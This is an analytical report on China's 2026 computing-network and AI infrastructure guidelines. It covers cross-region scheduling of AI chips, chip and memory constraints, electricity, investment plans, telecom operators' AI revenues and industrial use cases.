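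The project has done well as a construction programme. China Daily reports more than 70 "computing power transmission corridors" between hubs and other important regions. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had moved into Inner Mongolia, with a combined investment of over 200 billion yuan. Xinhua reports that builders in Qingyang are working on the first phase of a centre designed for 108 EFLOPS.

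It is harder to tell whether the project has moved eastern work to the west, because neither report gives the share of western capacity that eastern customers use. Inner Mongolia's data centres could fill with work from Beijing, a few hundred kilometres away, while Gansu's stayed half empty.

### How a job would move through the network

MIIT set out the rules for sharing computing in its May 2025 action plan, and a national construction scheme describes the procedure. The system has one national node, regional nodes and industry-specific nodes. The government had approved 17 regional nodes by September 2026.

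For example, a car-parts maker in Suzhou might need 64 chips for three days to train an inspection model on 5 terabytes of pictures. The prices below are assumptions.

1. Registration. A data centre in Qingyang signs up with its regional service centre and receives an identifier for its chips, a code for their owner, industry, location, type and specification. After the owner files it with the national node, the chips enter the regional catalogue.
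2. Monitoring. The data centre connects to the regional node through a standard interface, which lets the node track how many chips are free. The node also passes information on use and trading to the national node.
3. Request. The car-parts maker asks the service centre for 64 chips of a certain type for 72 hours.
4. Matching. The service centre searches one system for free chips and another for network routes, because a cheap site on a slow link could finish later than an expensive one nearby. It finds chips in Suzhou at 8 yuan an hour each and in Qingyang at 6 yuan.
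5. Moving the data. The customer picks Qingyang, and a telecom operator opens a temporary line. The pictures take 11 hours to arrive at 1 Gbps, or 67 minutes at 10 Gbps.
6. Running. The data centre loads the customer's program and starts training. It saves a copy of the unfinished model every hour or so, to avoid starting again if a chip fails.
7. Billing. MIIT's plan suggests charging by the "card-hour", one AI chip for one hour. The job uses 4,608 of them and costs 27,648 yuan, against 36,864 yuan in Suzhou. The finished model then goes back over the same line.

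At step 5, if the customer's rental starts before the pictures arrive, 64 chips sit idle for 11 hours. That costs the customer 4,224 yuan, nearly half of what they saved by sending the job west.

Under the scheme, provincial communications administrations run the identifiers and monitoring, while companies build the trading and matching systems. MIIT's plan aimed to connect the leading companies' public computing by 2026 and nearly all of China's public computing by 2028. "Public" seems to mean computing offered to outside customers, which would exclude chips that a company keeps for its own use.

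### Where the process breaks down

In June 2025 MIIT said in 中国电子报 that it wanted computing to become as convenient to use as water and electricity. Unlike electricity, which is the same whichever power station produced it, computing varies with the chip. An hour on one AI chip can do as much work as several hours on another, but it is useless to a customer whose program won't run on that chip.

Pan Helin told 每日经济新闻 on the day the guidelines came out that the problems include mismatched chips and the lack of a common scheduling protocol. Pan also warned that sending data between regions puts privacy at risk, and that encrypting the data to protect it uses more energy.

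#### Different chips

Programmers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips, using its CUDA tools. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, and other Chinese chipmakers have their own. Moving a program from one set of tools to another can take engineers days or months, depending on how much of the code is specific to one chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. In the Suzhou example, a scheduler might find 64 free chips in Qingyang that the customer could not use that week because its program had not been adapted to them.

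Using several kinds of chip on one job is harder still. In training, each chip usually processes a share of the data, and then all the chips exchange results before the next step. If 1,000 fast chips and 1,000 chips half as fast all get equal shares, the fast chips finish early and wait, and the 2,000 together do no more work than the 1,000 fast ones would alone. Engineers can recover much of the loss by giving the slower chips smaller shares, but they also have to handle different amounts of memory and small differences in how chips round numbers. Under its plan, MIIT aims for mixed clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 chips.

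#### No common way to schedule

China has many scheduling platforms. MIIT's plan mentions a supercomputing internet, a separate China Computing Net, and platforms belonging to provinces and companies. MIIT wants to upgrade all of them to common standards. These platforms can use an identifier to tell what a chip is, but they also need a shared way to reserve it, start and stop a job, and agree on the bill. Without a shared way to reserve chips, two platforms could sell the same idle chips to two customers.

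Connecting platforms in pairs is slow. Under a draft plan from Chongqing, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, the city's platform would be linked with one other province's in 2025 and five in 2027. Joining all 31 provincial-level regions in pairs would take 465 links, compared with only 31 if they used a common protocol.

Companies also need a reason to take part. Large cloud companies have their own customers and schedulers, and they might help a competitor by listing idle chips in a shared market. In June 2026, seven government bodies said they would "guide" internet platform companies to connect and pool their scattered computing power, according to 证券时报. Pan's complaint about unclear business models applies here, since someone has to pay the scheduler and compensate a customer whose job fails halfway.

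#### Data that has to stay where it is

A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside data centre, and a bank may not want to send its own data there. Encrypting the data in transit doesn't solve this, because the data centre's chips normally have to decrypt it before processing it.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it is typically thousands of times slower, which is too slow for training a large model. The alternative is a chip with a sealed area that even the data centre's staff can't read. This usually slows AI work by only a few percent, though the customer has to trust the chip's maker. Pan's warning about energy therefore applies mainly to homomorphic encryption. Moving the model to the data is often simplest, which is a good reason to have regional and edge sites.

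#### The cost of moving data

The Suzhou company saves 9,216 yuan on chips by running the job in Qingyang. The move is worthwhile if the temporary line costs 3,000 yuan, but not if it costs 10,000. A smaller job on the same pictures, using 8 chips for six hours, would save only 96 yuan, so it should stay in Suzhou.

Training large language models is at the other extreme. Sending 60 terabytes of training text at 10 Gbps takes about 13 hours, and 10,000 chips might then work on it for two months. If each chip-hour cost 2 yuan less, the developer would save almost 29 million yuan. The network is therefore most useful for jobs that need a lot of computing per terabyte of data. Many small companies have jobs that need little computing per terabyte, unless they only want to send questions to a model that is already running.

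### How much of the computing is connected and in use

Xinhua reported in July that a national monitoring and scheduling platform had connected about 70 percent of China's AI computing. This is a big achievement if the platform receives reliable data from all those sites, because officials could see where chips sit idle. But Xinhua does not say how much of this computing the platform can assign to jobs. Chongqing's draft put the AI computing that its hub could schedule centrally at 30 EFLOPS in 2025, about 2 percent of the national total, and set a target of 110 EFLOPS for 2027.

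In Zhengzhou, Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of Sugon's Henan subsidiary, told Xinhua that scheduling across several centres and smoothing out the peaks had raised use "across the network" from less than 50 percent to full. Sugon's business depends on such systems, and Cao did not give dates, explain how use was measured or list the centres included. Demand for AI also rose steeply, so the chips might have reached full use without better scheduling.

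Officials can measure how full a data centre is in several ways, so they could report very different figures for the same building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) cites a reported occupancy of about 76 percent for the Horinger area in Inner Mongolia, which is a share of the cabinets. An owner may also count the hours for which customers have rented the chips. Engineers are usually more interested in how much of a chip's peak speed a program achieves, and 40 percent is respectable for training. If 76 percent of a site's cabinets are occupied, customers rent the chips in them 80 percent of the time, and programs reach 40 percent of peak speed, the site delivers about 24 percent of its theoretical capacity.

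### The size of China's AI computing

周 and 赵 (2026) report in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* that China's AI computing capacity grew by 146 percent in the year to the end of September. In the last column of the table, one EFLOPS is treated as equivalent to about 1,000 Nvidia H100s.

| Date | AI computing capacity | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million |
| Announced in June 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | 1.9 million |
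| End of June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.2 million |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | 2.6 million |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 EFLOPS | 9.8 million |

The five-year plan's 2030 target requires growth of about 37 percent a year from September 2026. At the recent pace, China would reach it in early 2028. The planners may have been cautious, or they may expect chips to be hard to get.

These totals cover many sites, owners and types of chip, so no developer can use more than a small part for one model. Horinger, a campus that uses Huawei's own chips, is among the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and company documents that its computing capacity equals 81,000 H100s, about 3 percent of the national total. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts that at roughly 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's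 data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s, and that the whole 1,882 EFLOPS is less than the capacity of two such sites. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

Adding up peak speeds also overstates what weaker chips can do, because chips with slow memory or poor software spend more time idle. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100 equivalents too but warns against relying on a simple count of operations. Official totals may also include older chips that are too slow for today's large models.

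China's share of the world's AI computing may be falling. Its capacity grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September, while the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The two counts use different methods, so the comparison is rough.

### Two trillion yuan or four

On 9 June 2026, a day before MIIT published the guidelines, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) was drafting it with other agencies. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state companies would run most of the centres and connect them by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips. Most of the money would come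 from government bonds and state investment funds. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the plan was at an early stage.

Trivium China (2026), a policy research firm, called the 2 trillion yuan figure "peanuts" and pointed out that officials had already made it public. It comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies will invest about $760 billion in 2026 alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because Bloomberg's figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and building costs are lower in China.

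In July, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi gave a larger figure, expecting 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, mostly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan in new direct* (2026). The two figures would be consistent if the state accounts for 2 trillion yuan and private companies for the rest, though neither report confirms this. The 4 trillion yuan is an expectation rather than a commitment by companies.

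The investment the NDRC expects in computing is plausible for the 2030 target. Epoch AI puts the cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the extra 8,210 EFLOPS targeted for 2030 in the five-year plan would cost about 4.4 trillion yuan, and 2 trillion yuan would buy less than half. Costs should fall as chips improve, but some of the money will also go on replacing old chips. In its own plan, however, MIIT expects telecom operators and large internet companies to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in all information infrastructure over the five years, which is less than the NDRC expects for computing alone.

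### Chips are the tighter limit

Chip production limits how much computing capacity China can add, even with enough funding. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Together they equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia will ship. To reach 9,800 EFLOPS, China needs the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s every year until 2030, almost twice Huawei's estimated 2026 output.

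Memory is the main obstacle. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data very quickly, and Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

| Huawei chips | Source of memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | A slower kind of memory, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | Foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in |
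| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028, when the state's data centres are supposed to form one network. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* also casts doubt on whether Chinese factories can keep to that timetable.

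Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and nine types passed a government security review in May, according to Bloomberg. These chips ease the shortage, but each new type makes it harder to schedule work across the network.

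China's official computing total rose by about 1,000 EFLOPS in the first nine months of 2026, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole year. Other Chinese chips and imports must account for much of the difference, and some may come from existing sites that officials had not previously counted.

Imports could quickly increase China's computing power. The United States has agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, but deliveries had not begun by June. Bloomberg interpreted this at the time as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence in Chinese chips. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so three million would also have more than doubled the national total. The 80 percent rule would keep most of them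 out of the state's network, though private companies could still buy them.

### Electricity

China's greatest strength in AI is its electricity supply. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, present China's huge construction of power plants as a way to narrow the gap with the United States. According to Xinhua, China's computing centres used almost as much electricity in 2025 as two Three Gorges dams produce in a year, or around 2 percent of national consumption.

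China looks able to power growth on the planned scale. Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent. At that rate, 9,800 EFLOPS would need about 25 gigawatts, including cooling. China has recently added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, although much of that is solar and produces nothing at night. Under the five-year plan, new large data centres should use less than 0.2 kilowatt-hours on cooling and other overheads for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers, down from 0.25. That would cut their total electricity use by about 4 percent.

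Cheap power gives data centres only a modest reason to move west. If Horinger's equipment lasts five years, each H100 equivalent costs about $1.80 an hour before electricity. Power at Inner Mongolia's price of 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour adds 13 cents. At 0.65 yuan, a plausible price in the east, it would add 24 cents, so the move saves between 5 and 6 percent. For a large site, the total can still be substantial. A China Mobile manager told Xinhua that the company's data centre in Zhongwei saves 100 million yuan a year compared with the east coast.

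The same arithmetic limits what officials call "computing-electricity coordination", in which data centres adjust their work to the supply of wind and solar power. A 500-megawatt solar plant feeds the computing park in Zhongwei through four dedicated lines, but its output probably averages only about 100 megawatts over a year. An owner who switched chips off at night would save 13 cents of electricity for every $1.80 of equipment left idle. Owners will therefore want to run their data centres all night on batteries or the grid, and coordination will mostly mean building data centres where the grid has spare power.

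### Would a connected network make AI cheaper?

In Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026), Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, argues that better infrastructure will ease bottlenecks in training and inference and reduce costs. Wang also argues that a connected network would let regions with spare computing capacity share it with regions that are short of it. 王 (2026), in *China veröffentlicht Leitlinien für KI- und digitale Infrastrukturentwicklung*, adds the example of underused new data centres in the west.

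The basic reasoning is sound because idle chips are expensive. At Horinger's costs, the equipment bill for an hour of useful work is $1.80 if the chips are always busy, $3.60 if they are busy half the time and $7.20 if they are busy a quarter of the time. Filling a half-idle data centre therefore saves far more than moving it to cheaper electricity.

The reports of 20 to 30 percent use date from 2025, before the latest surge in demand, so it is unclear how much capacity is still idle. Huawei's customers are queuing for chips, which suggests that suitable ones are not sitting unused in western China. Much of the spare capacity may therefore be old, hard to program or badly connected. A scheduler can fix only the bad connections, and only with the operators' help.

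Sharing computing capacity between regions also helps less than it would in a country with several time zones. All of China officially keeps Beijing time, and most people use AI during the same working hours, so data centres in different provinces tend to be busy at the same time. Data centres can gain more by running inference during the day and training at night. A large data centre can do this on its own, but a small one may need the national network to find enough training jobs.

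Even if owners' costs fall, customers won't necessarily pay less. When chips are scarce, an owner can rent out idle ones without lowering the price. Wang gives no prices, and the success stories are hard to interpret. Xinhua quotes Xie Chunhua, who runs a one-person software business in Yichang, as saying that a local scheme had greatly reduced the cost of computing. The scheme offers shared computing but also helps its members obtain government vouchers to pay for it, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from sharing.

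## AI services, devices and industrial uses

Operators that build this much computing capacity need customers for it. Tasks 6 and 10 to 13 of the guidelines describe what operators could sell.

### From rented chips to finished services

The *智能算力服务研究报告 (2026)*, by a research institute under MIIT, defines an AI computing service as one that pools different AI chips and lets customers use them over the internet and pay by usage. Operators can sell this computing in several forms, and the ministry wants more of the two forms in the middle of the table.

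| What the customer buys | What the operator provides | What the customer still does | Usual charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Hardware, power and cooling | Installs software, trains and runs models | Per chip-hour |
| A platform | Also tools for training models and building agents | Brings data and builds the product | Per chip-hour, plus storage |
| A ready model | Also a trained model | Sends it questions or files | Per token |
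| A finished application | Everything | Uses it | Monthly fee |

MoMA, China Mobile's platform for ready-made models, offers many models through one connection and can choose among them for the customer, according to the company's *2026 Interim Results* (2026). If a small model costs a tenth as much as a large one and can handle 80 percent of requests, sending it those requests cuts the total cost by 72 percent compared with using the large model for everything. The customer then depends on the platform to recognise which requests are hard.

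China Telecom has a similar platform called TokenHub, and both companies now describe selling tokens as a main line of business. China Mobile has set up a Token Office. But at an assumed average price of 1 yuan per million tokens, the 140 trillion tokens a day that China was processing in March 2026 would bring in about 51 billion yuan a year, while China Mobile alone earns about 700 billion yuan a year from communications. Token use is growing very fast, but prices may fall nearly as fast. Operators have already seen this pattern with mobile data. Traffic on China Mobile's phones rose by 16 percent in the first half of 2026, while its communications revenue fell.

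The ministry also wants agents to run in the cloud, where they can keep working while their owners' computers are off. These agents, however, need standing permission to open their owners' files and accounts.

The special action on AI computing services is for customers who can't assemble computing power, data, models and applications themselves. China Policy describes platforms that combine these, meant to speed up the use of AI in key industries.

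### A hinge factory buys "network plus AI"

In task 12, the ministry asks for modular packages of networks and AI for small and medium-sized firms. Suppose a factory in Ningbo makes 10,000 door hinges a day, and 1 percent have scratches or badly drilled holes. One inspector spends 2.5 seconds checking each hinge, which takes about seven hours a day. The factory asks its telecom operator for an automatic inspection system.

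The operator's technician starts with the camera and lights, because no model can find a scratch that doesn't show in the picture. A five-megapixel camera looking at an area 10 centimetres wide records a 0.2-millimetre scratch as about five pixels, which is enough to detect it. The exposure has to be very short to avoid blur, because a hinge on a belt moving at 20 centimetres a second travels half a pixel in a ten-thousandth of a second.

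An ordinary fibre line can carry 300-kilobyte pictures sent every three seconds, which need less than 1 Mbps. The operator still puts a small computer beside the belt so that sorting continues if the line fails. The fibre then carries only model updates and a sample of the pictures.

The operator already has a general model for finding defects in metal and adapts it on its cloud platform with pictures of the factory's hinges. Collecting 200 defective hinges takes two days. Collecting 200 examples of a rare flaw that affects one hinge in 10,000 would take 200 days, so the model also learns what a good hinge looks like and flags anything unusual. For two weeks, the system only records its results while the inspector keeps checking every hinge. After that, it controls a jet of air that blows rejected hinges off the belt.

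Suppose the system catches 95 percent of defective hinges and wrongly rejects 1 percent of good ones. It then rejects 95 defective hinges a day, misses 5, and rejects 99 good ones. More than half of the rejected hinges are good, so someone has to check all the rejects, which takes about 50 minutes a day.

| Monthly bill | Yuan |
|---|---|
| Fibre line | 300 |
| Rent for the camera, lights and computer | 900 |
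| Defect-detection model and updates | 1,000 |
| Support | 500 |
| Total | 2,700 |

If the inspector costs 7,000 yuan a month, the time saved is worth about 6,200 yuan and the factory gains 3,500 yuan after paying the bill. If the system wrongly rejects 5 percent of good hinges instead of 1 percent, the gain falls to about 1,800 yuan. The factory gains nothing unless it has other work for the inspector or can operate without one.

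A small factory might value the operator's support more than the AI model itself. If the system starts rejecting more hinges, the cause could be a dirty lens, a failed light, a software update or a new batch of steel. Separate suppliers could blame each other, while an operator that sold the whole package has to find the fault. The factory should settle in the contract whether it can take its pictures and adapted model to another supplier, or it could be tied to the operator.

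In its plan for AI in manufacturing, MIIT encourages local governments to give firms vouchers, which can lower their costs for computing and AI models. The plan also supports telecom operators in becoming suppliers of AI services to industry.

### Inspection and patrols over 5G

The hinge factory does not need 5G because its camera never moves. Wireless links are more useful on vehicles and robots, on production lines that are often rearranged, and in places where heat or moving machinery would damage cables.

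At a cold-rolling mill in Anshan, the steelmaker Ansteel uses cameras linked by 5G to look for surface flaws in moving steel strip, which can tear the strip or damage a roller. In a 2021 collection of industrial 5G cases, MIIT reported that the system detected more than 95 percent of common defects. Estimating the savings would also require the rate of false alarms.

In an equipment patrol, a robot, drone or fixed camera replaces a worker's regular round. It reads gauges, detects unusual sounds and uses an infrared camera to find overheated parts. Huawei reported that cameras and AI cut a patrol of power lines in Shenzhen from 20 days to two hours. Most of the time saved was travel, since workers no longer had to visit every tower. A better test would compare how many faults the cameras and workers on foot found or missed.

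Most published cases come from the companies that sell the systems. 中移智库, for example, reports improvements in efficiency, cost and safety from China Mobile's own factory projects. GSMA's *Operator Best Practices AI Large Model Empowering Verticals Use Cases* (2025) covers manufacturing, public services, health, education and customer service. GSMA describes the previous edition as a set of typical cases from operators' perspectives. These collections can give factory managers ideas, but they can't show how often projects fail or how many customers stop paying after the trial.

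### Fifty thousand industrial networks

In July 2026, MIIT and seven other authorities published a guideline for the industrial internet, with a goal of 50,000 industrial 5G private networks by 2030. A private network reserves 5G capacity for one site. A factory may have its own base stations and keep its data on site, or share a telecom operator's equipment with guaranteed speed and delay.

More than 25,000 "5G + industrial internet" projects have started across the country, according to *Guideline Propels Industrial Internet into AI Era* (Tang, 2026). That is about half the target number of private 5G networks, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a project may use the public 5G network and one private network can support several projects. MIIT's January plan for AI and the industrial internet sets a different target, for at least 50,000 firms to upgrade their industrial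 networks by 2028, according to 中国电子报. Those firms could use fibre or better factory cabling instead of 5G.

China has roughly 500,000 industrial firms with annual sales above 20 million yuan. Even at one network per firm, 50,000 private networks would reach only a tenth of them, probably the larger ones. Most small manufacturers will use ordinary broadband or public 5G, so the packages in task 12 could reach many more firms than the private networks.

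The July guideline also sets a target for the core industrial internet industry to produce more than 2.5 trillion yuan of value added by 2030. Tang reports that the core industry is now worth over 1.6 trillion yuan and "drives" about 2.5 trillion yuan of value added in industry. Tang's 2.5 trillion yuan figure is a different measure from the target, so China has not already met the target. If the 1.6 trillion yuan figure is comparable with the target, the core industry needs to grow by about 10 percent a year.

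### Phones, home devices and robots

An AI phone, one of the devices in task 10, usually runs a small model itself and sends harder requests to a data centre. A model with three billion parameters takes up about 1.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. The phone has to read all of that from memory for every token it generates, so memory that delivers 70 gigabytes a second limits it to about 47 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A model ten times as large would need 15 gigabytes, more memory than most phones have.

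Operators influence this market mainly as retailers, because they sell phones with their contracts and can order devices with their own AI services preinstalled. China Mobile had sold 2.3 million such devices by mid-2026, about one for every 440 of its mobile customers.

The AI Plus initiative's goal of more than 70 percent uptake by 2027 includes these devices. A commentary in China Electronics News, CENA (2025), counts connected cars, AI phones and smart home devices toward the goal and treats 70 percent as an optimistic estimate. The uptake figure depends heavily on what counts as an AI device. If all new phones counted and people replaced theirs every three years, two-thirds of phones would count after two years, even if nobody used the AI features.

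The ministry wants robots to be more closely integrated with telecom networks. A robot that depends on a network needs a communication module, a small board with a radio and a processor. Its maker has to test the module in motion because the connection can drop briefly when the robot moves from one base station's area to the next. A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres during a half-second gap, so it must be able to stop or avoid people without the network. China Mobile has built 45 demonstration applications for home robots, but that figure doesn't measure how many robots are in people's homes.

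### Assistants, care, health and schools

Lingxi, China Mobile's version of the personal assistant in task 11, already has more than 130 million monthly users, equal to about 13 percent of the company's mobile customers. The company has put AI functions beside phone calls in its app, which makes the assistant easy to find. Monthly users include people who tried it once, so time spent or tasks completed would better measure how much people use it.

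Task 11 also covers home care, which is harder to do well. Suppose a camera in an old woman's flat is used to detect falls. A small model in the camera or the home router estimates the position of her head, hips and feet in each frame. If she drops quickly to the floor and stays there, the system alerts her family, and the video can stay in the flat.

A fall-detection system can register lying down on the sofa or playing with a grandchild on the floor as a fall. If an older woman falls once in three years and the system gives one false alarm a month, her family receives 36 false alarms for every real one and may well stop responding. A system that first asks aloud whether she is all right, and alerts the family only if she doesn't answer, could remove most of the false alarms, though it would slightly delay real alerts.

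Task 13 covers health monitoring, care for children and old people, and "intelligent classrooms". China Mobile's largest published example in health is a cloud service for medical scans under the public insurance system. The service covers more than 90 million insured people and nearly 1,900 hospitals, around 5 percent of China's hospitals. It lets a doctor at one hospital open a scan made at another instead of ordering it again. Sharing scans is valuable even without AI, and the coverage figures don't show how many scans an AI model examines.

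AI can mark spoken English in the classroom or show a teacher which exercises most pupils got wrong. The ministry wants such services to be precise and widely available, but it gives no measure of health or learning. Every school could install these systems without improving pupils' results, so trials comparing similar classes with and without them would be more useful than counting the schools that have them.

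### What is a high-value scenario?

The guidelines call for more than 30 "high-value typical scenarios", which Xinhua translates as "use cases", by 2028. A scenario is a kind of use, such as visual inspection, rather than a site or a customer, so the number of scenarios is a very poor measure of adoption. Ten thousand factories that inspect parts with cameras could count as one scenario, and 31 pilots of different uses, each with a single customer, could meet the target.

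It isn't clear which uses count toward the target. The published goals list it directly after the goal for network autonomy, so it could refer to uses inside telecom networks, such as diagnosing faults. China Mobile uses the term "high-value scenarios" this way, and by its own count had reached level 4 autonomy in 21 of them by the middle of 2026, within weeks of the guidelines' publication. If the ministry accepted that list, one company would already have met more than two-thirds of the target, but the 21 may not count if the ministry means services for factories and hospitals.

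In its explanation in 中国电子报, MIIT gives no selection criteria and doesn't say who will choose. For similar targets, it has usually invited companies to submit cases, had experts review them and published a list of winners. That process rewards well-presented projects, and companies have little reason to submit failures. The manufacturing plan sets larger targets of 500 typical scenarios and 1,000 industrial agents by 2027, but these are also counts of examples. The number of paying customers, renewal rates and the share of eligible sites using a service would be better measures.

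### Do customers pay?

The table uses the operators' accounts for the first half of 2026 as a rough test. The figures are from China Mobile's results, China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) and a release by China Unicom (2026). China Telecom's profit figure is from The Standard's *China Telecom interim profit down 15pc slashes dividend by 11pc* (2026), and its newer share is from 杨 (2026), *中国电信：2026年第三季度净利润66.2亿元*. Changes are from a year earlier.

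| Operator | Traditional revenue, billion yuan | Newer revenue, billion yuan | Newer share | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 350.4 (−5.7%) | Computing 52.9 (+14.0%), AI 49.3 (+0.9%) | 22.6% | −6.3% |
| China Telecom | 213.0 (about −3%) | "Intelligence" 31.1 (+7.1%) | 12.8% | −14.9% |
| China Unicom | 136.1 (about −4%) | Computing 41.9 (+13%) | 23.5% | −34.6% |

The companies define the newer business differently, so the shares aren't comparable. China Unicom's traditional revenue here is its service revenue minus computing revenue, and the change in China Telecom's traditional revenue is estimated from its published shares.

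At all three operators, the newer business is growing and the traditional business is shrinking. China Mobile's revenue rose by about 6.9 billion yuan in computing and AI but fell by about 21 billion in communications. It did better in 2025, when revenue from its principal businesses rose by 0.7 percent and computing revenue by 11.1 percent, according to its *2025 Annual Results*. TelecomLead's *China Mobile Reports Stable Revenue Growth in 2025* states that computing and AI made up 20.2 percent of the total that year. Their share has kept rising in 2026, but nearly half of the latest increase in share came from the fall in communications revenue.

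Part of that fall comes from a tax change. *中国移动上半年营运收入同比下降1.1%，算力业务成增长引擎，AIDC收入大增486%* (张, 2026) reports that value-added tax on mobile data, messages and broadband rose from 6 to 9 percent on 1 January 2026. Operators report revenue without the tax, so if customers pay the same price as before, reported revenue falls by about 2.8 percent. This could explain nearly all of China Telecom's decline, but at most half of China Mobile's.

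China Mobile says its total revenue grew once the tax change is excluded. This is plausible, but the growth came from sales of phones and other devices, which rose by 11.2 percent. Revenue from its principal businesses probably fell by about 1 percent, even with the tax effect removed. A press report, *中国移动前三季度净利同比降7.9%，云算力等其他业务收入增长近10%* (李, 2026), attributes the growth in "other" revenue to cloud and computing, but China Mobile defines that line as mainly phones and devices.

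The companies also use the term "AI" broadly in their accounts. China Mobile's AI services include video entertainment, online shopping and digital services for industry, and its computing services include online file storage. Revenue from its narrower AI computing category more than doubled to 5.3 billion yuan, but that was only 1.2 percent of revenue from its principal businesses. China Telecom's growth also depends on the category used. Its "intelligence" revenue rose 7.1 percent, while revenue from its older category of digital services for industry fell 6.6 percent, according to The Standard.

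Revenue from AI computing may not bring much profit either. China Mobile has 112.7 EFLOPS of AI computing, some of it rented from others, equal to about 113,000 H100s. Its half-year revenue of 5.3 billion yuan from this computing works out at about 11 yuan, or $1.60, an hour for each H100 equivalent. Equipment at Huawei's Horinger site costs about $1.80 an hour on the same basis, before electricity. The comparison is rough, because China Mobile uses some of its chips itself, added others during the half-year and may have paid less for its equipment. The company reports that more than 90 percent of its working capacity is in use, so low use would not explain low profits.

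The operators' results did not improve in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue from China Mobile's principal businesses fell by 5.1 percent, according to its *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). China Telecom's intelligence revenue was about 15.1 billion yuan, slightly below its quarterly average for the first half. Caixin's *三大运营商三季报净利下降 现金流逆势增长* (2026) reported that profits fell at all three operators, and by more than 30 percent at China Unicom.

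### Pan Helin's forecast

In June, the MIIT adviser Pan Helin told 每日经济新闻 that operators would raise their income by selling networks, models and computing together. Pan expected large-scale use to begin in "lights-out" factories, which run with almost no workers, followed by AI phones, computers and robots. So far, income has risen for the newer services but not for the operators as a whole. The first-half results cover less than four months after the guidelines came out, which is too short a period to test a forecast for several years. To offset the fall in China Mobile's communications income, its computing and AI income would have had to grow by about three times as many yuan as it did in the first half.

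Pan also named fragmented standards, a shortage of people with the right skills and unclear business models as obstacles. The ministry admits that business models are a problem too. At the hinge factory, for example, the operator earns 2,700 yuan a month but has to pay for equipment, site visits and retraining whenever the factory changes its product. The operator makes money only if it can reuse most of the work for many similar factories.

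Pan also forecast that new hardware would bring equipment makers large orders. China Mobile's payments for fixed assets fell by 11.8 percent in the first nine months of 2026, to 103.3 billion yuan, according to 李. But its unfinished construction grew from 61.8 billion to 97.6 billion yuan, so some bills may come later. Spending is also shifting towards computing and AI. According to a broker's note summarised in CFi.CN's *中国移动算力智能服务爆发 半年报韧性与新动能凸显* (2026), China Mobile's first-half investment grew by 71.3 percent for computing networks and 85.2 percent for AI networks. China Unicom's investment in computing rose by more than 80 percent, to about 9 billion yuan. Makers of AI chips, servers and optical links are therefore likely to get the large orders Pan expects, while makers of ordinary base stations may get fewer.

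## Supervision, security and standards

The last four tasks of the guidelines cover supervision, security, standards and ratings. MIIT has more to supervise as operators put AI into their networks and services, and it plans to use AI for part of that work.

### Managing the network with the network

The ministry's slogan for task 14 is 以网管网, "managing the network with the network". Writing in 中国电子报, the ministry describes an online "decision centre" that would display data, analyse the state of the market and warn of risks. Under the sector's more detailed five-year plan, the ministry would keep a digital file on each company and use AI models to search the data for signs of rule-breaking. The plan also describes a central platform for data on important telecom services, which provincial communications administrations could use too.

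The plan doesn't list what goes into the files, but its other provisions suggest they would include licences, phone numbers from allocation to withdrawal, equipment permits, measurements of network quality and users' complaints.

Suppose a shop that sells phone cards registers 3,000 new numbers in a week, ten times its usual total, and most of them start making calls in another province the next day. Neither fact breaks a rule. A model that compares the shop with thousands of others would flag it as unusual and send an alert to the provincial administration. An official could then ask the operator for the registration records, inspect the shop, or decide that a new factory nearby explains the activity.

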